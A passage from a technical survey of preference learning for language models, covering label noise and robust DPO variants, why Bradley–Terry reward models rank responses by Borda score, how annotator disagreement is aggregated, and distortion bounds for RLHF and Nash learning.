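| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

Accuracy stayed close to the share of labels that were still correct, as one would expect if the model had learned the flipping rule along with the real preferences. The noise harmed the policy much more. With 10% of labels flipped, the reward implied by the policy still ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly, but the judge usually preferred the starting model's responses, so training had made the model worse despite the high accuracy.

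The effects were smaller on UltraFeedback. Plain DPO's accuracy fell from 68% to 52% with 40% of labels flipped. Its win rate fell from 67% to 56% with 20% flipped, then rose to 64% with 40% flipped, even though its accuracy was by then close to chance. Xu and colleagues do not explain this recovery. The AI judge may have favored some feature that the flipped labels happened to encourage, such as length.

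Label noise also hurt larger models. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, Mistral-7B trained with plain DPO beat its starting model only 35% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B still won 56% of comparisons. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Gao, Alon and Metzler, in which a 10% increase in flips could reduce the win rate by 30%. The damage from a given flip rate seems to vary widely with the data, the model and the pattern of errors.

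### Small errors on nearly unanimous choices

The Bradley–Terry model is very sensitive to small errors in labels on which almost everyone agrees, even though these look like the safest part of a dataset. Because its margins add up, the model predicts how A compares with B from how each compares with C, even if nobody has compared A and B directly.

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows how unstable a preference model's prediction can be. In its example, people prefer A to C 99% of the time and B to C 98% of the time. The predicted odds of A over B are therefore 99 to 49, or a 67% chance that people prefer A.

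Suppose two training runs fit the first preference slightly differently, one at 99.99% and the other at 98.01%. The first run then predicts that people will choose A over B 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts an even split. (The paper prints 96% for the first run, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

The swing is so large because margins grow without limit as a probability approaches one. Probabilities of 98.01%, 99% and 99.99% differ by less than two percentage points, but their margins are 3.9, 4.6 and 9.2. In this example, a small change in the first probability moves the prediction for A and B by about 22 times as much. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this multiplier can be arbitrarily large if the known preferences are close enough to certain.

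A few one-sided label errors can have the same effect. If two labels in every hundred wrongly favour C over A, the share favouring A over C falls from 99% to 97%, and the predicted chance that people prefer A to B falls from 67% to 40%. Uniform flips would not reverse the order, but a 5% flip rate would still reduce the 67% to 54%.

This could matter for safety data, where nearly everyone rejects some responses and developers need to know which of the others is best. A neural reward model also uses the text of A and B, so it may be less sensitive than the formula suggests.

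### Robust DPO and why it needs the flip rate

If developers know the flip rate, they can correct for uniform noise. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this by changing the loss. Let L be the ordinary DPO loss for a recorded label, and L′ the loss if that label were reversed. Their robust loss is:

robust loss = [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the robust loss on noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. Let T be the loss on the true label and F the loss on the false one. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is true, and the numerator of the robust loss is (1 − ε)T − εF. With probability ε it is false, and the numerator is (1 − ε)F − εT. In the average, weighted by these probabilities, the F terms cancel and the coefficient of T is (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε. Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves T, the ordinary loss on the true label.

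In the short-answer example with uniform flips, the short answer is preferred in 54% of the labels. The robust loss with ε = 30% corrects this to (0.54 − 0.30)/0.40, or 60%, the true share. The policy again gives the short answer 98% of the time.

This correction needs more data. For a simplified type of policy, and if the training responses cover the relevant features well, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the shortfall in average reward is at most of this order:

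(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

Here d is the number of policy parameters and n is the number of labelled pairs. Keeping the bound constant at a flip rate of ε therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is about 3 times as many at 20%, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

At ε = 30%, the robust loss gives the recorded label a weight of 1.75 and the reversed label a weight of −0.75. Because of the negative weight, the loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, with no minimum. A network that can fit each label separately could therefore increase its margins indefinitely. The proof rules this out by limiting the size of the parameters, but in real training only stopping prevents it.

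Chowdhury and colleagues tested the loss on film reviews. They asked GPT-2 large to continue reviews in a positive tone, used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, plain DPO scored 0.88 on average and robust DPO 0.99, the same as plain DPO on clean labels. The correction also raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94 when they used a separate reward model and reinforcement learning.

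These results depend on the developer having roughly the right value of ε, which they cannot determine from the labels alone. If 54% of labels favor one response, the true preference could be 60% with 30% of labels flipped, or 54% with none flipped. If the developer assumes a 30% flip rate when no labels are flipped, the loss treats real disagreement as noise and overstates the majority's share.

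Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known flip rate in the theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. Comparing accuracy on held-out labels is reasonable if the errors are uniform, because flips then reduce every candidate model's advantage over chance by the same factor. But if annotators prefer long answers, the held-out labels share this bias, and cross-validation favours the model that has learned it best.

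### What the other corrections assume

Label smoothing is the simplest alternative. It uses the same two losses as robust DPO but adds them, as (1 − ε)L + εL′. This pulls the target closer to one half, as a second round of flips would, so it doesn't undo the original flips. It does stop the model from becoming certain on the basis of one label. With ε = 10%, for example, the best margin for a pair with a single label is 2.2, while under plain DPO it is infinite.

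*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that, with ordinary labels, the training loss on the pairs with the strongest preferences quickly fell to zero and the reward model learned superficial patterns. Softer labels prevented this and significantly improved the model's performance.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) propose a more cautious method, DPO-PRO, in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. It is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains against the worst case within a range of possible data. DPO-PRO varies only the preference share, whereas earlier versions for DPO also varied the prompts and responses, which Kim and colleagues argue made them too conservative and hard to compute. If the observed share is q, DPO-PRO considers every value within √(ρq(1 − q)) of q, where ρ sets the amount of caution, and trains on the value that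 gives the current model the highest loss.

When this range includes one half, the best margin is zero and the policy keeps its starting odds between the two responses. With ρ = 0.01, an observed share of 54% gives a range of 49–59%, so the policy learns nothing from the pair. DPO-PRO also needs a share for each pair, either from several annotators or from an AI judge's stated confidence. With a single yes-or-no label per pair, it is identical to plain DPO.

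In the short-answer example used to compare these methods, label smoothing and robust DPO both use the true share of wrong labels, which is 30% for uniform flips and 18% for one-sided errors. DPO-PRO uses ρ = 0.01.

| Method | Short answer given, uniform flips | Short answer given, one-sided errors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 83% | 4% |
| Label smoothing | 65% | 11% |
| Robust DPO | 98% | 0.6% |
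| DPO-PRO | 50% | 23% |

Of the four methods, robust DPO is the best for uniform flips and the worst for one-sided errors. It corrects for uniform flips, which pull shares towards 50%, so it lowers the 42% share of labels that favour the short answer when it should raise it. The cautious methods limit the damage from one-sided errors but lose some of the correct signal under uniform flips. None of the four recovers the right answer when the errors are one-sided.

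Kim and colleagues report that DPO-PRO was consistently more robust than plain DPO and earlier variants. In their UltraFeedback experiments, they took preference shares from a reward model and mixed each with its opposite, which is equivalent to flipping every label with the same probability. These experiments therefore don't test the case where caution helps most.

Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. Their method, FA-DPO, alternates between training the policy and training a small model that predicts flips from length, predictability and margin. It can reverse a label if the estimated flip rate exceeds one half. But the estimated rate doesn't depend on which response the annotator meant to choose, so the method doesn't directly describe an annotator who only makes mistakes in favour of long answers. Their proof that the flip estimates converge also assumes that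 the policy already predicts the true preferences, which is what the training is supposed to achieve.

Pan and colleagues' SelectiveRM discards suspicious labels instead of correcting them. Each label is a score for a single response, which the method compares with the model's predictions for similar texts. It excludes labels that match these predictions poorly from the training objective. The developer sets the share of data to keep, which should roughly equal the share of correct labels, so this method also needs an estimate of the noise rate.

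Pan and colleagues report that SelectiveRM outperforms earlier methods on several benchmarks. They also prove a bound on its error, but only for the responses it keeps. The method assumes that similar texts deserve similar scores and that wrong labels stand out from their neighbours. It can therefore catch an occasional careless click, but not a bias towards length that most annotators share. A real minority preference might also stand out, and the method would then discard it as an error.

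Flipping suspicious labels carries the same risk, although it has worked in some tests. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest measured preferences made the reward model worse, and that flipping their labels improved it. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that contradicted a model's preferences, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a summarisation dataset. DPO then improved the starting model more than it did with the original labels. The flipped labels were more useful on average, but this doesn't show that every original label was wrong.

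A small set of carefully checked labels would provide some of the missing information. *CleanRM* (2026) combines noisy feedback with a few clean labels. The checked labels help with one-sided errors only if the people who check them don't share the bias.

### When there is little noise to correct

Corrections can also make a model worse. Xu and colleagues compared several methods on the original labels, then again after flipping 20% of the labels according to their rule. The table shows Pythia-1B's win rate against its starting model.

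| Method | UltraFeedback, original | UltraFeedback, 20% flipped | HH_Golden, original | HH_Golden, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 67.0% | 56.4% | 87.0% | 30.0% |
| Label smoothing | 66.7% | 66.1% | 88.4% | 62.3% |
| Robust DPO | 65.6% | 54.9% | 77.3% | 53.6% |
| FA-DPO | 66.9% | 66.9% | 88.7% | 82.9% |

Plain DPO had the highest win rate on the original UltraFeedback labels, although the differences are too small to mean much with 1,000 test prompts. On the original HH_Golden labels, robust DPO did almost 10 points worse than plain DPO.

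FA-DPO did best on the flipped data, but the test favored it because FA-DPO estimates flips with the same kind of statistical model that generated them. Xu and colleagues did make the task harder by giving the estimator only the length features. On the original UltraFeedback labels, where any errors were real, FA-DPO ranked pairs more accurately than plain DPO (73% against 68%) but didn't produce a better policy.

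The choice of method depends on how likely the developer thinks serious label errors are. On HH_Golden, robust DPO scores 10 points lower than plain DPO when the labels are clean, but when 10% of them are flipped, it wins 83% of comparisons while plain DPO wins 34%. On UltraFeedback, robust DPO does slightly worse than plain DPO whether or not labels are flipped.

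## What does one reward model learn from people who disagree?

Annotators can disagree even when every label records what they really want. A reward model gives each response only one score, so fitting it to conflicting choices settles the conflict by a rule that is implied by the loss, not written down by a developer. Under fairly simple conditions, the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda score, which is how often people prefer a response to a random alternative. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a voting rule based on this score in the eighteenth century.

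### Why the reward ranks by Borda score

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this result for RLHF. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof and traces its main equation back through Bradley and Terry to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

For a single prompt, developers draw two responses independently from the same pool, and a randomly chosen person picks one. P(y ≻ z) is the share of people who prefer response y to response z. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the reward model can give each response any score.

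For the wine-stain pair, the slope of the loss was σ(m) − 0.7, the predicted share minus the actual share. Raising r(y) widens the margin of y over every alternative at once, so the slope with respect to r(y) is proportional to the average of these differences:

average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]

At the best fit the slope is zero, which gives:

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z) = Borda score of y

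The predicted chance that y beats a random alternative therefore equals the actual chance. Let f(t) be the average over z of σ(t − r(z)), which is the predicted chance for a response with reward t. This function rises with t because σ does, and it is the same for every response because all responses are compared with the same alternatives. So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

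If one response always wins, its score grows without limit, so there is no best fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO follows the same rule. A response's Borda score determines how much training raises its probability relative to the starting model, so its final probability also depends on its starting probability.

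### Red, green and blue

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the rule with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. A colour gets one point each time a person ranks it above another colour. Red wins with 7 points, ahead of blue with 6 and green with 2, even though a majority ranks blue first.

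If every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives red a margin of 0.31 over blue. The table compares the model's predictions with the actual choices.

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Every prediction is wrong by 18 points, but the errors cancel for each colour. Red beats a random alternative 70% of the time in both columns, and blue 60%, as the proof requires. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy would answer "red" about 21 times as often as "blue".

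Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a failure because they think a model should give the answer that most people rank first. But one argument for red is that nobody ranks it last, while two of the five people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and cite the standard complaint that it therefore favours bland ones. Rankings alone can't settle whether red or blue is the better answer, because they don't show how much the two people dislike blue.

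Green's influence is harder to defend. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. Green is nobody's first choice, yet including it can put red ahead, depending on how often green appears. If red and blue are equally common, red leads only when green makes up more than a fifth of the pool.

For a chatbot, a language model usually writes the responses in the pool, so the pool's make-up depends on what that model tends to write. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often write the same answer in many slightly different ways, and each version counts as another alternative. They describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. The developer then has to decide which responses count as close.

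Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in survey data. The Pew Research Center asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated a score for each option among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. When all four options were equally common in the pool, the third option had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it second or third. The fourth option had the highest average score. Moving a fifth of the pool's weight between options changed the Borda winner. The researchers selected this question from many, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen, but they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

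Cleaning the labels can change the winner too. Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority choice before fitting the reward model. Blue would then win both of its contests and get the highest reward. Halpern and colleagues identify this as a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. So a step that looks like noise removal can change how disagreements are settled.

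### When the conditions of the proof fail

The proof assumes that every response is compared with the same mix of alternatives. In real datasets, one response may be compared mostly with weak alternatives and another mostly with strong ones. The predicted and actual win rates still match for each response, but only over the alternatives it was compared with. The function f then differs between responses, so a higher win rate no longer guarantees a higher reward. This is often desirable, since a win over a weak alternative is little evidence of quality, but the resulting order depends partly on which responses were compared with each other.

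The proof also assumes that each response's score can be adjusted independently. A neural network computes all its scores from shared parameters, so changing one score changes others. The resulting ranking can even contradict a unanimous preference. Suppose a reward model can only reward or penalize length, and everyone ranks a thorough ten-sentence answer first, a one-sentence answer second and a rambling two-sentence answer last. The best fit rewards length, because that matches both comparisons involving the ten-sentence answer. The model therefore ranks the rambling answer above the one-sentence answer, although everyone prefers the latter.

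Halpern and colleagues describe a general result of this kind by Ge and colleagues. For any loss function in a broad family that includes Bradley–Terry, some set of responses and annotators leads a linear reward model to reverse a preference that all the annotators share. Later work extended the result to more flexible models. These proofs show that such reversals can happen, but not that they are common, especially in large networks, which can use many more features than length.

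Siththaranjan and colleagues trained language-model reward models on HH-RLHF, where labels disagree because some follow instructions to judge helpfulness and others follow instructions to judge harmlessness. A reward model has no information about which instructions a label follows. The researchers tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The combined model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness (68.2%, against 72.6% for the helpfulness model), so its scores were a compromise that matched neither set of instructions.

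### How much people care hardly counts

The Borda score depends on how many people prefer a response and very little on how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 60% of people value A above B by 2 units, and 40% value B above A by 6. Each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with their own values, so the first group picks A 88% of the time and the second group picks it 0.2% of the time. Overall, the share of choices that go to A is:

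0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.002 = 53%

A therefore gets a reward 0.12 higher than B's, although B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy produces A 76% of the time. If the reward were average utility, the odds would be about 160,000 to 1 in favour of B.

If the minority preferred B by 60 units instead of 6, the reward would barely change. A's share of the choices would fall from 52.9% to 52.8%, because these people already choose B almost every time and each choice counts only once.

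The comparison of average utilities assumes that a unit of utility means the same for everyone. In the Bradley–Terry model, the unit measures how consistently people choose, which may differ from how much the choice matters to them. Someone with mild but consistent tastes would appear to care a great deal, and someone torn over a decision that affects their health might appear almost indifferent. Anyone who doubts that utility can be compared between people will find the example less troubling, but they will also lack a reason to think that the Borda ranking is right.

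Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the difference between the two rankings by showing that, if people always choose what they value more, a response's Borda score is its average percentile in each person's own ranking of the alternatives. Average utility uses the values themselves. Percentiles stop at 0 and 100, so a person who finds a response disastrous lowers its Borda score little more than one who finds it merely poor. The researchers add that this can be an advantage, because giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

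Except for some unusual distributions, ranking responses by average utility and by Borda score gives the same order if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The rankings can differ when some responses divide people more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, an option was worth twice its number in half the choices and nothing in the other half. Average utility keeps rising all the way to 1, but the Borda score drops from about 0.9 to 0.45 once the options pass 0.8. The fitted reward closely followed the Borda score.

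Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that a reward model can fail to rank responses by average utility even when the majority prefers the response with higher average utility in every pair. The Borda score adds up the share of people who prefer a response to each alternative, so a response that wins several comparisons by large margins can score higher than one that beats every alternative narrowly.

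### What the fit recovers, and how quickly

The Bradley–Terry model in the colour example gets every pair wrong and is still the best available fit. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the best fit as the one that minimises the average KL divergence between the actual and predicted splits of choices, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. When no set of scores reproduces the choices, training finds the closest set by this measure, so the pairs that developers happen to compare most often have the most influence.

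They also work out when an exact fit exists. One sufficient condition is that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two separate sources. The score is then the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the first source produces the response divided by the probability that the second does. A developer can meet this condition by taking good answers from one generator and bad answers from another. If the developer instead creates each good answer by editing a bad one, the two are closely linked, and the Bradley–Terry model may not fit. The researchers acknowledge that independence is hard to test on real text.

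With limited data, the accuracy of the fitted ranking depends on margin and connectivity. A large true margin protects a pair's order, because an error smaller than the margin can't reverse it. Connectivity measures how firmly the comparisons tie the scores together. If annotators compare short answers mostly with short ones and long answers mostly with long ones, the order within each group may be clear, but the data will say little about how the groups compare. Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound that combines the two. For any threshold k:

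accuracy ≥ share of pairs with a true margin of at least k − D · C / (k²λ)

Here λ is the connectivity, C grows as the reward model becomes more flexible and shrinks with more data, and D is a constant. This version of the bound assumes that true scores exist and that the reward model can represent them.

Pukdee and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by fitting simple reward models to 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They evaluated all the models on UltraFeedback prompts, using labels from a separate, stronger reward model.

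| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety-related datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. Its 78% accuracy also supports the earlier doubt about Cleanlab's figures, since a dataset with nearly half its labels wrong would be unlikely to produce it. But the comparison covers only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. UltraFeedback also had the advantage that its training and test prompts came from the same source.

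Better margins and connectivity help the fit reach its target sooner, but they don't correct the target. Pukdee and colleagues showed this with artificial choices that no set of scores could reproduce. As the data grew from 128 comparisons to 131,072, the fitted scores' average error relative to the closest Bradley–Terry model fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The error in the predicted choice probabilities fell much less, from 10.2 percentage points to 6.6. When the choices did follow the Bradley–Terry model, the same increase in data reduced the probability error from 6.9 points to 2.8.

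### Can average utility be recovered?

Average utility has a technical argument in its favour as well as a moral one. Choices depend only on the margins between scores, so no amount of data can reveal a constant added to all of one person's scores. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, a rule that combines people's scores for one response at a time is unaffected by these constants only if it is a weighted sum. This excludes, for example, maximising the score of the worst-off person. Average utility is the weighted sum that counts everyone equally. The Borda score is also unaffected, but the result doesn't cover it because it depends on the other responses in the pool.

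Ordinary preference data can't identify the response with the highest average utility. In the example above, 53% of choices favoured A, but B had the higher average utility. Another population, in which everyone prefers A by 0.12 units, would produce the same 53%. A method that uses only anonymous choices must pick the same response for both populations, so it will be wrong about one of them.

Shirali and colleagues prove a stronger version. In any population, multiplying the strength of everyone's preferences by 100 and then adding enough indifferent people to make the original group 1% of the total leaves average utility unchanged, but turns nearly all the labels into coin flips. With a large enough multiplier, a dataset of any given size becomes indistinguishable from pure noise. No method can therefore guarantee to beat a random ranking in every such population.

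These proofs rely on the worst case, so a method can still succeed if it makes an assumption about how people disagree or collects more information from them.

### Assuming that disagreement is symmetric

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes that people's values are spread symmetrically around the average. For every person whose preference for A over B is stronger than average by some amount, there is another whose preference is weaker by the same amount. Many standard economic models of choice have this property.

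Under this assumption, symmetry makes the votes split evenly if A and B have the same average utility. If A's average utility rises while the spread stays the same, A's share of the votes rises too. The majority therefore chooses the response with the higher average utility in each pair.

Even under this assumption, standard training can rank responses in the wrong order, because it fits a single set of scores to the size of every majority. Aouad and colleagues show how this happens when the differences between responses follow a normal distribution. Training then recovers a weighted average of people's preferences, weighting each person by the variance of their choices. People who choose predictably get less weight, and those with the firmest preferences get almost none.

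The sign estimator changes the loss so that training favours the scores that agree with the most individual choices, whatever the size of the margin. In the colour example it ranks blue first, then red, then green, which matches the majority on all three pairs. (Majorities can also form a cycle, which no ranking matches, but the symmetry assumption rules this out.) Because the loss counts agreements, it changes in jumps, so training uses a smooth approximation that becomes steeper over time.

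Aouad and colleagues prove that, under linear utilities and some further conditions on the data, the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many comparisons.

Their test used 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a utility function to each simulated person and treated the average function as the truth. Standard training ranked roughly 13% of pairs differently from this average, and the sign estimator less than 8%. The angle between the estimated and true directions of preference was 63° with standard training and 41° with the sign estimator.

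The researchers didn't impose symmetry on the simulated people, so the method tolerates some departure from it. The estimator also beat a method that sorted annotators into groups and fitted a reward model to each. But two simulated people typically differed by only about 10 percentage points, and a language model imitating a person may leave out their strongest or strangest views. The researchers also didn't train a policy on the estimated utilities.

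The assumption fails when a minority cares more than the majority. In the example with gaps of 2 and 6, A still gets 53% of the choices, so the sign estimator also ranks A higher. It makes the same mistake in an example that Aouad and colleagues use to criticise standard training, in which 70% of people slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. With only two options, any method that follows the majority will make this mistake in such cases.

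### Learning more about the annotators

If developers know which labels came from the same person, they can learn something about how much people differ. Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO. Ordinary DPO treats the share of people who choose A as if it were σ(average margin), which is accurate only when people mostly agree. They add the next term that matters in the approximation:

share choosing A ≈ σ(m̄) + ½ σ″(m̄) · V

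Here m̄ and V are the mean and variance, across people, of the margin between the two responses, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. The usual kinds of estimator can't give a consistent estimate of V from anonymous data, so the method pairs each comparison with another by the same annotator.

The correction works best when disagreement is mild. In the example with gaps of 2 and 6, where m̄ is −1.2 and V is 15.4, the corrected formula predicts that 97% of choices will favour A, but the actual figure is 53%. Without the correction, the prediction is 23%, which is closer.

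With much more information, an exact method exists. Suppose one person of every type labels every pair, where a type is a group of people with the same scores. Shirali and colleagues prove that a loss for training the policy directly can then find the best policy for average utility. That loss learns only from pairs on which all the types agree. The reason lies in the logistic function, because the odds that everyone independently picks A rather than everyone picking B are:

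exp(sum of everyone's margins)

Dividing the logarithm of these odds by the number of people gives the average margin. In the running example, a group of five annotators in the right proportions has three with a margin of 2 and two with a margin of −6. Their margins add up to −6, and dividing by five gives the correct average, −1.2.

All five of these people would pick the same response in only about 17 of every 10,000 comparisons, and the method would discard the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that direct methods like DPO cannot avoid this waste, because no loss that reliably finds the right policy can also use the comparisons on which the types disagree. A developer who wants to use all the data has to fit a separate reward model for each type and average them, which takes more compute and storage.

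Somewhat less information may be enough if preferences have a simple structure. Halpern and colleagues describe studies in which utilities are linear in known features of the responses. One comparison per annotator can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views, but two can, under mild conditions, reveal the whole distribution of preferences. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can achieve much the same in a related model.

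Response times are another possible source, and an interface can record them without asking annotators anything extra. Halpern and colleagues note that the time someone takes to choose can carry information about how strong their preference is. The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology, suggests how. In this model, a person gradually accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold for one option. With equal thresholds, the model gives the same choice probabilities as the Bradley–Terry model, and the average decision time is proportional to tanh(d/2)/d, where d is the gap in value between the options.

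In the running example, people with a gap of 6 would take about 44% as long to decide as people with a gap of 2. The population in which everyone prefers A by 0.12 would produce the same votes as this mixed population but take about 70% longer on average. Recording decision times could therefore distinguish the two populations even though their anonymous votes are the same.

Treating a fast choice as a sign of strong preference depends on everyone having the same threshold for deciding, because a cautious person takes longer than an impulsive one with the same preference. It also depends on separating the time spent deciding from the time spent reading, which is difficult when one response fills a page and the other is three sentences long. A developer who used this method would also give extra weight to annotators who click without reading.

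## Who loses when one reward stands for everyone, and how much?

A single reward can fail to favor the response that people would value most on average. How large that loss is and who bears it are separate questions, because a policy can do well on average and still fail a small group badly.

### How much average utility can go missing?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the average loss with a ratio from voting theory called distortion:

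distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy

A method's distortion is the value people could have had divided by the value the method gives them, measured in the population where that ratio is worst. A distortion of 2 means that people in that population get half the value they could have had, even if the method learns from unlimited comparisons. The loss in a typical population may be smaller.

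In their model, each person values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s · (u(A) − u(B)))

The precision s sets how reliably people's choices follow their values. At s = 5, a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. Gölz and colleagues write this precision as β, but it is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.

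Some loss is unavoidable if each person gives only one comparison. Suppose s is 5, and 20% of people value response X at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 80% value X at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority picks X over any alternative 99.3% of the time and the majority picks it 38% of the time, so X wins half its comparisons. The alternatives also split evenly against each other, because each person is indifferent between them. Since every comparison is equally likely to go either way, no method can tell X from the rest. But X has an average utility of 0.20, and each alternative has only 0.08. With many responses to choose from, any method will nearly always pick an alternative, whose average utility is 2.5 times lower than X's.

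The logistic function causes this loss because it flattens out. A gap of 1 is ten times as large as a gap of 0.1, but it moves the choice probability only four times as far from one half. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

If each person gives several comparisons, a method that tracks which choices come from the same person might find X. But the same limit applies to any method that gives little weight to a response that loses a majority vote against every other response, as RLHF does without a KL constraint.

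Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit exactly. It trains a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every other policy within the allowed KL divergence. The proof takes only a few steps. For any two responses,

share preferring y to z − ½ ≤ s · (¼ · average utility of y − ℓ · average utility of z)

Here ¼ is the slope of the logistic function at zero, where it is steepest, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and s. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the best policy, so the left side is at least zero on average. The Nash policy's average utility is therefore at least 4ℓ times the best achievable, and 1/(4ℓ) equals the limit above.

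RLHF without a KL limit puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score. The proof must then use the inequality twice, which squares the guarantee.

| Precision s | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst case for Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
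| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

RLHF's true worst-case distortion may be lower than the value in the last column, but Gölz and colleagues prove that it is at least about s when s is large, roughly twice the figure for Nash learning. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis.

These ratios depend on what counts as zero utility. Adding 1 to every utility in the example with X would leave every choice unchanged but reduce the ratio from 2.5 to 1.1. A distortion of 2.5 is alarming if a response with utility 0 is useless to the person who gets it, but much less so if that response is still a decent answer.

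### When the comparisons come from a different model

The bounds for RLHF get far worse when a KL limit keeps the policy near its starting model and the compared responses come from a different source. In one example, there are three responses, A, B and C, and the precision is 10. One person in a thousand values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. A's average utility is then about a hundred times B's.

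C beats A and B almost every time. B beats C in about 10 comparisons out of 10,000, because a few people favor B, and A beats C in about 6. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the fitted reward for B is about 0.5 higher than for A. People asked to choose directly between A and B would pick A 73% of the time, but those comparisons are too rare to affect the fit.

This does no harm if the policy can write C. But if the starting model never writes C, the policy must choose between A and B, and with β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities it favours B by more than 150 to 1. Gölz and colleagues use a case of this kind to prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s. If developers also choose the two responses in a pair jointly rather than independently, the distortion can exceed any bound that depends only on s. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in both cases because it never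 reduces the comparisons to one set of scores.

The same weakness affects public rankings of chatbots. Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top-ranked model could therefore be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

Later work makes the exponential result look less threatening. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study RLHF with clipped rewards, where extreme scores are truncated before the policy is trained. They trace the exponential growth to the mismatch between the model that wrote the compared responses and the model that training starts from. Let M be an upper bound on the log of the ratio between the probabilities the two models give a response. In a representative setting, distortion then grows roughly in proportion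 to s · M. With no mismatch, it grows in proportion to s, which matches the best possible method up to a constant factor. In the example with A, B and C, M is infinite because the starting model never writes C. According to the paper's lay summary, the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

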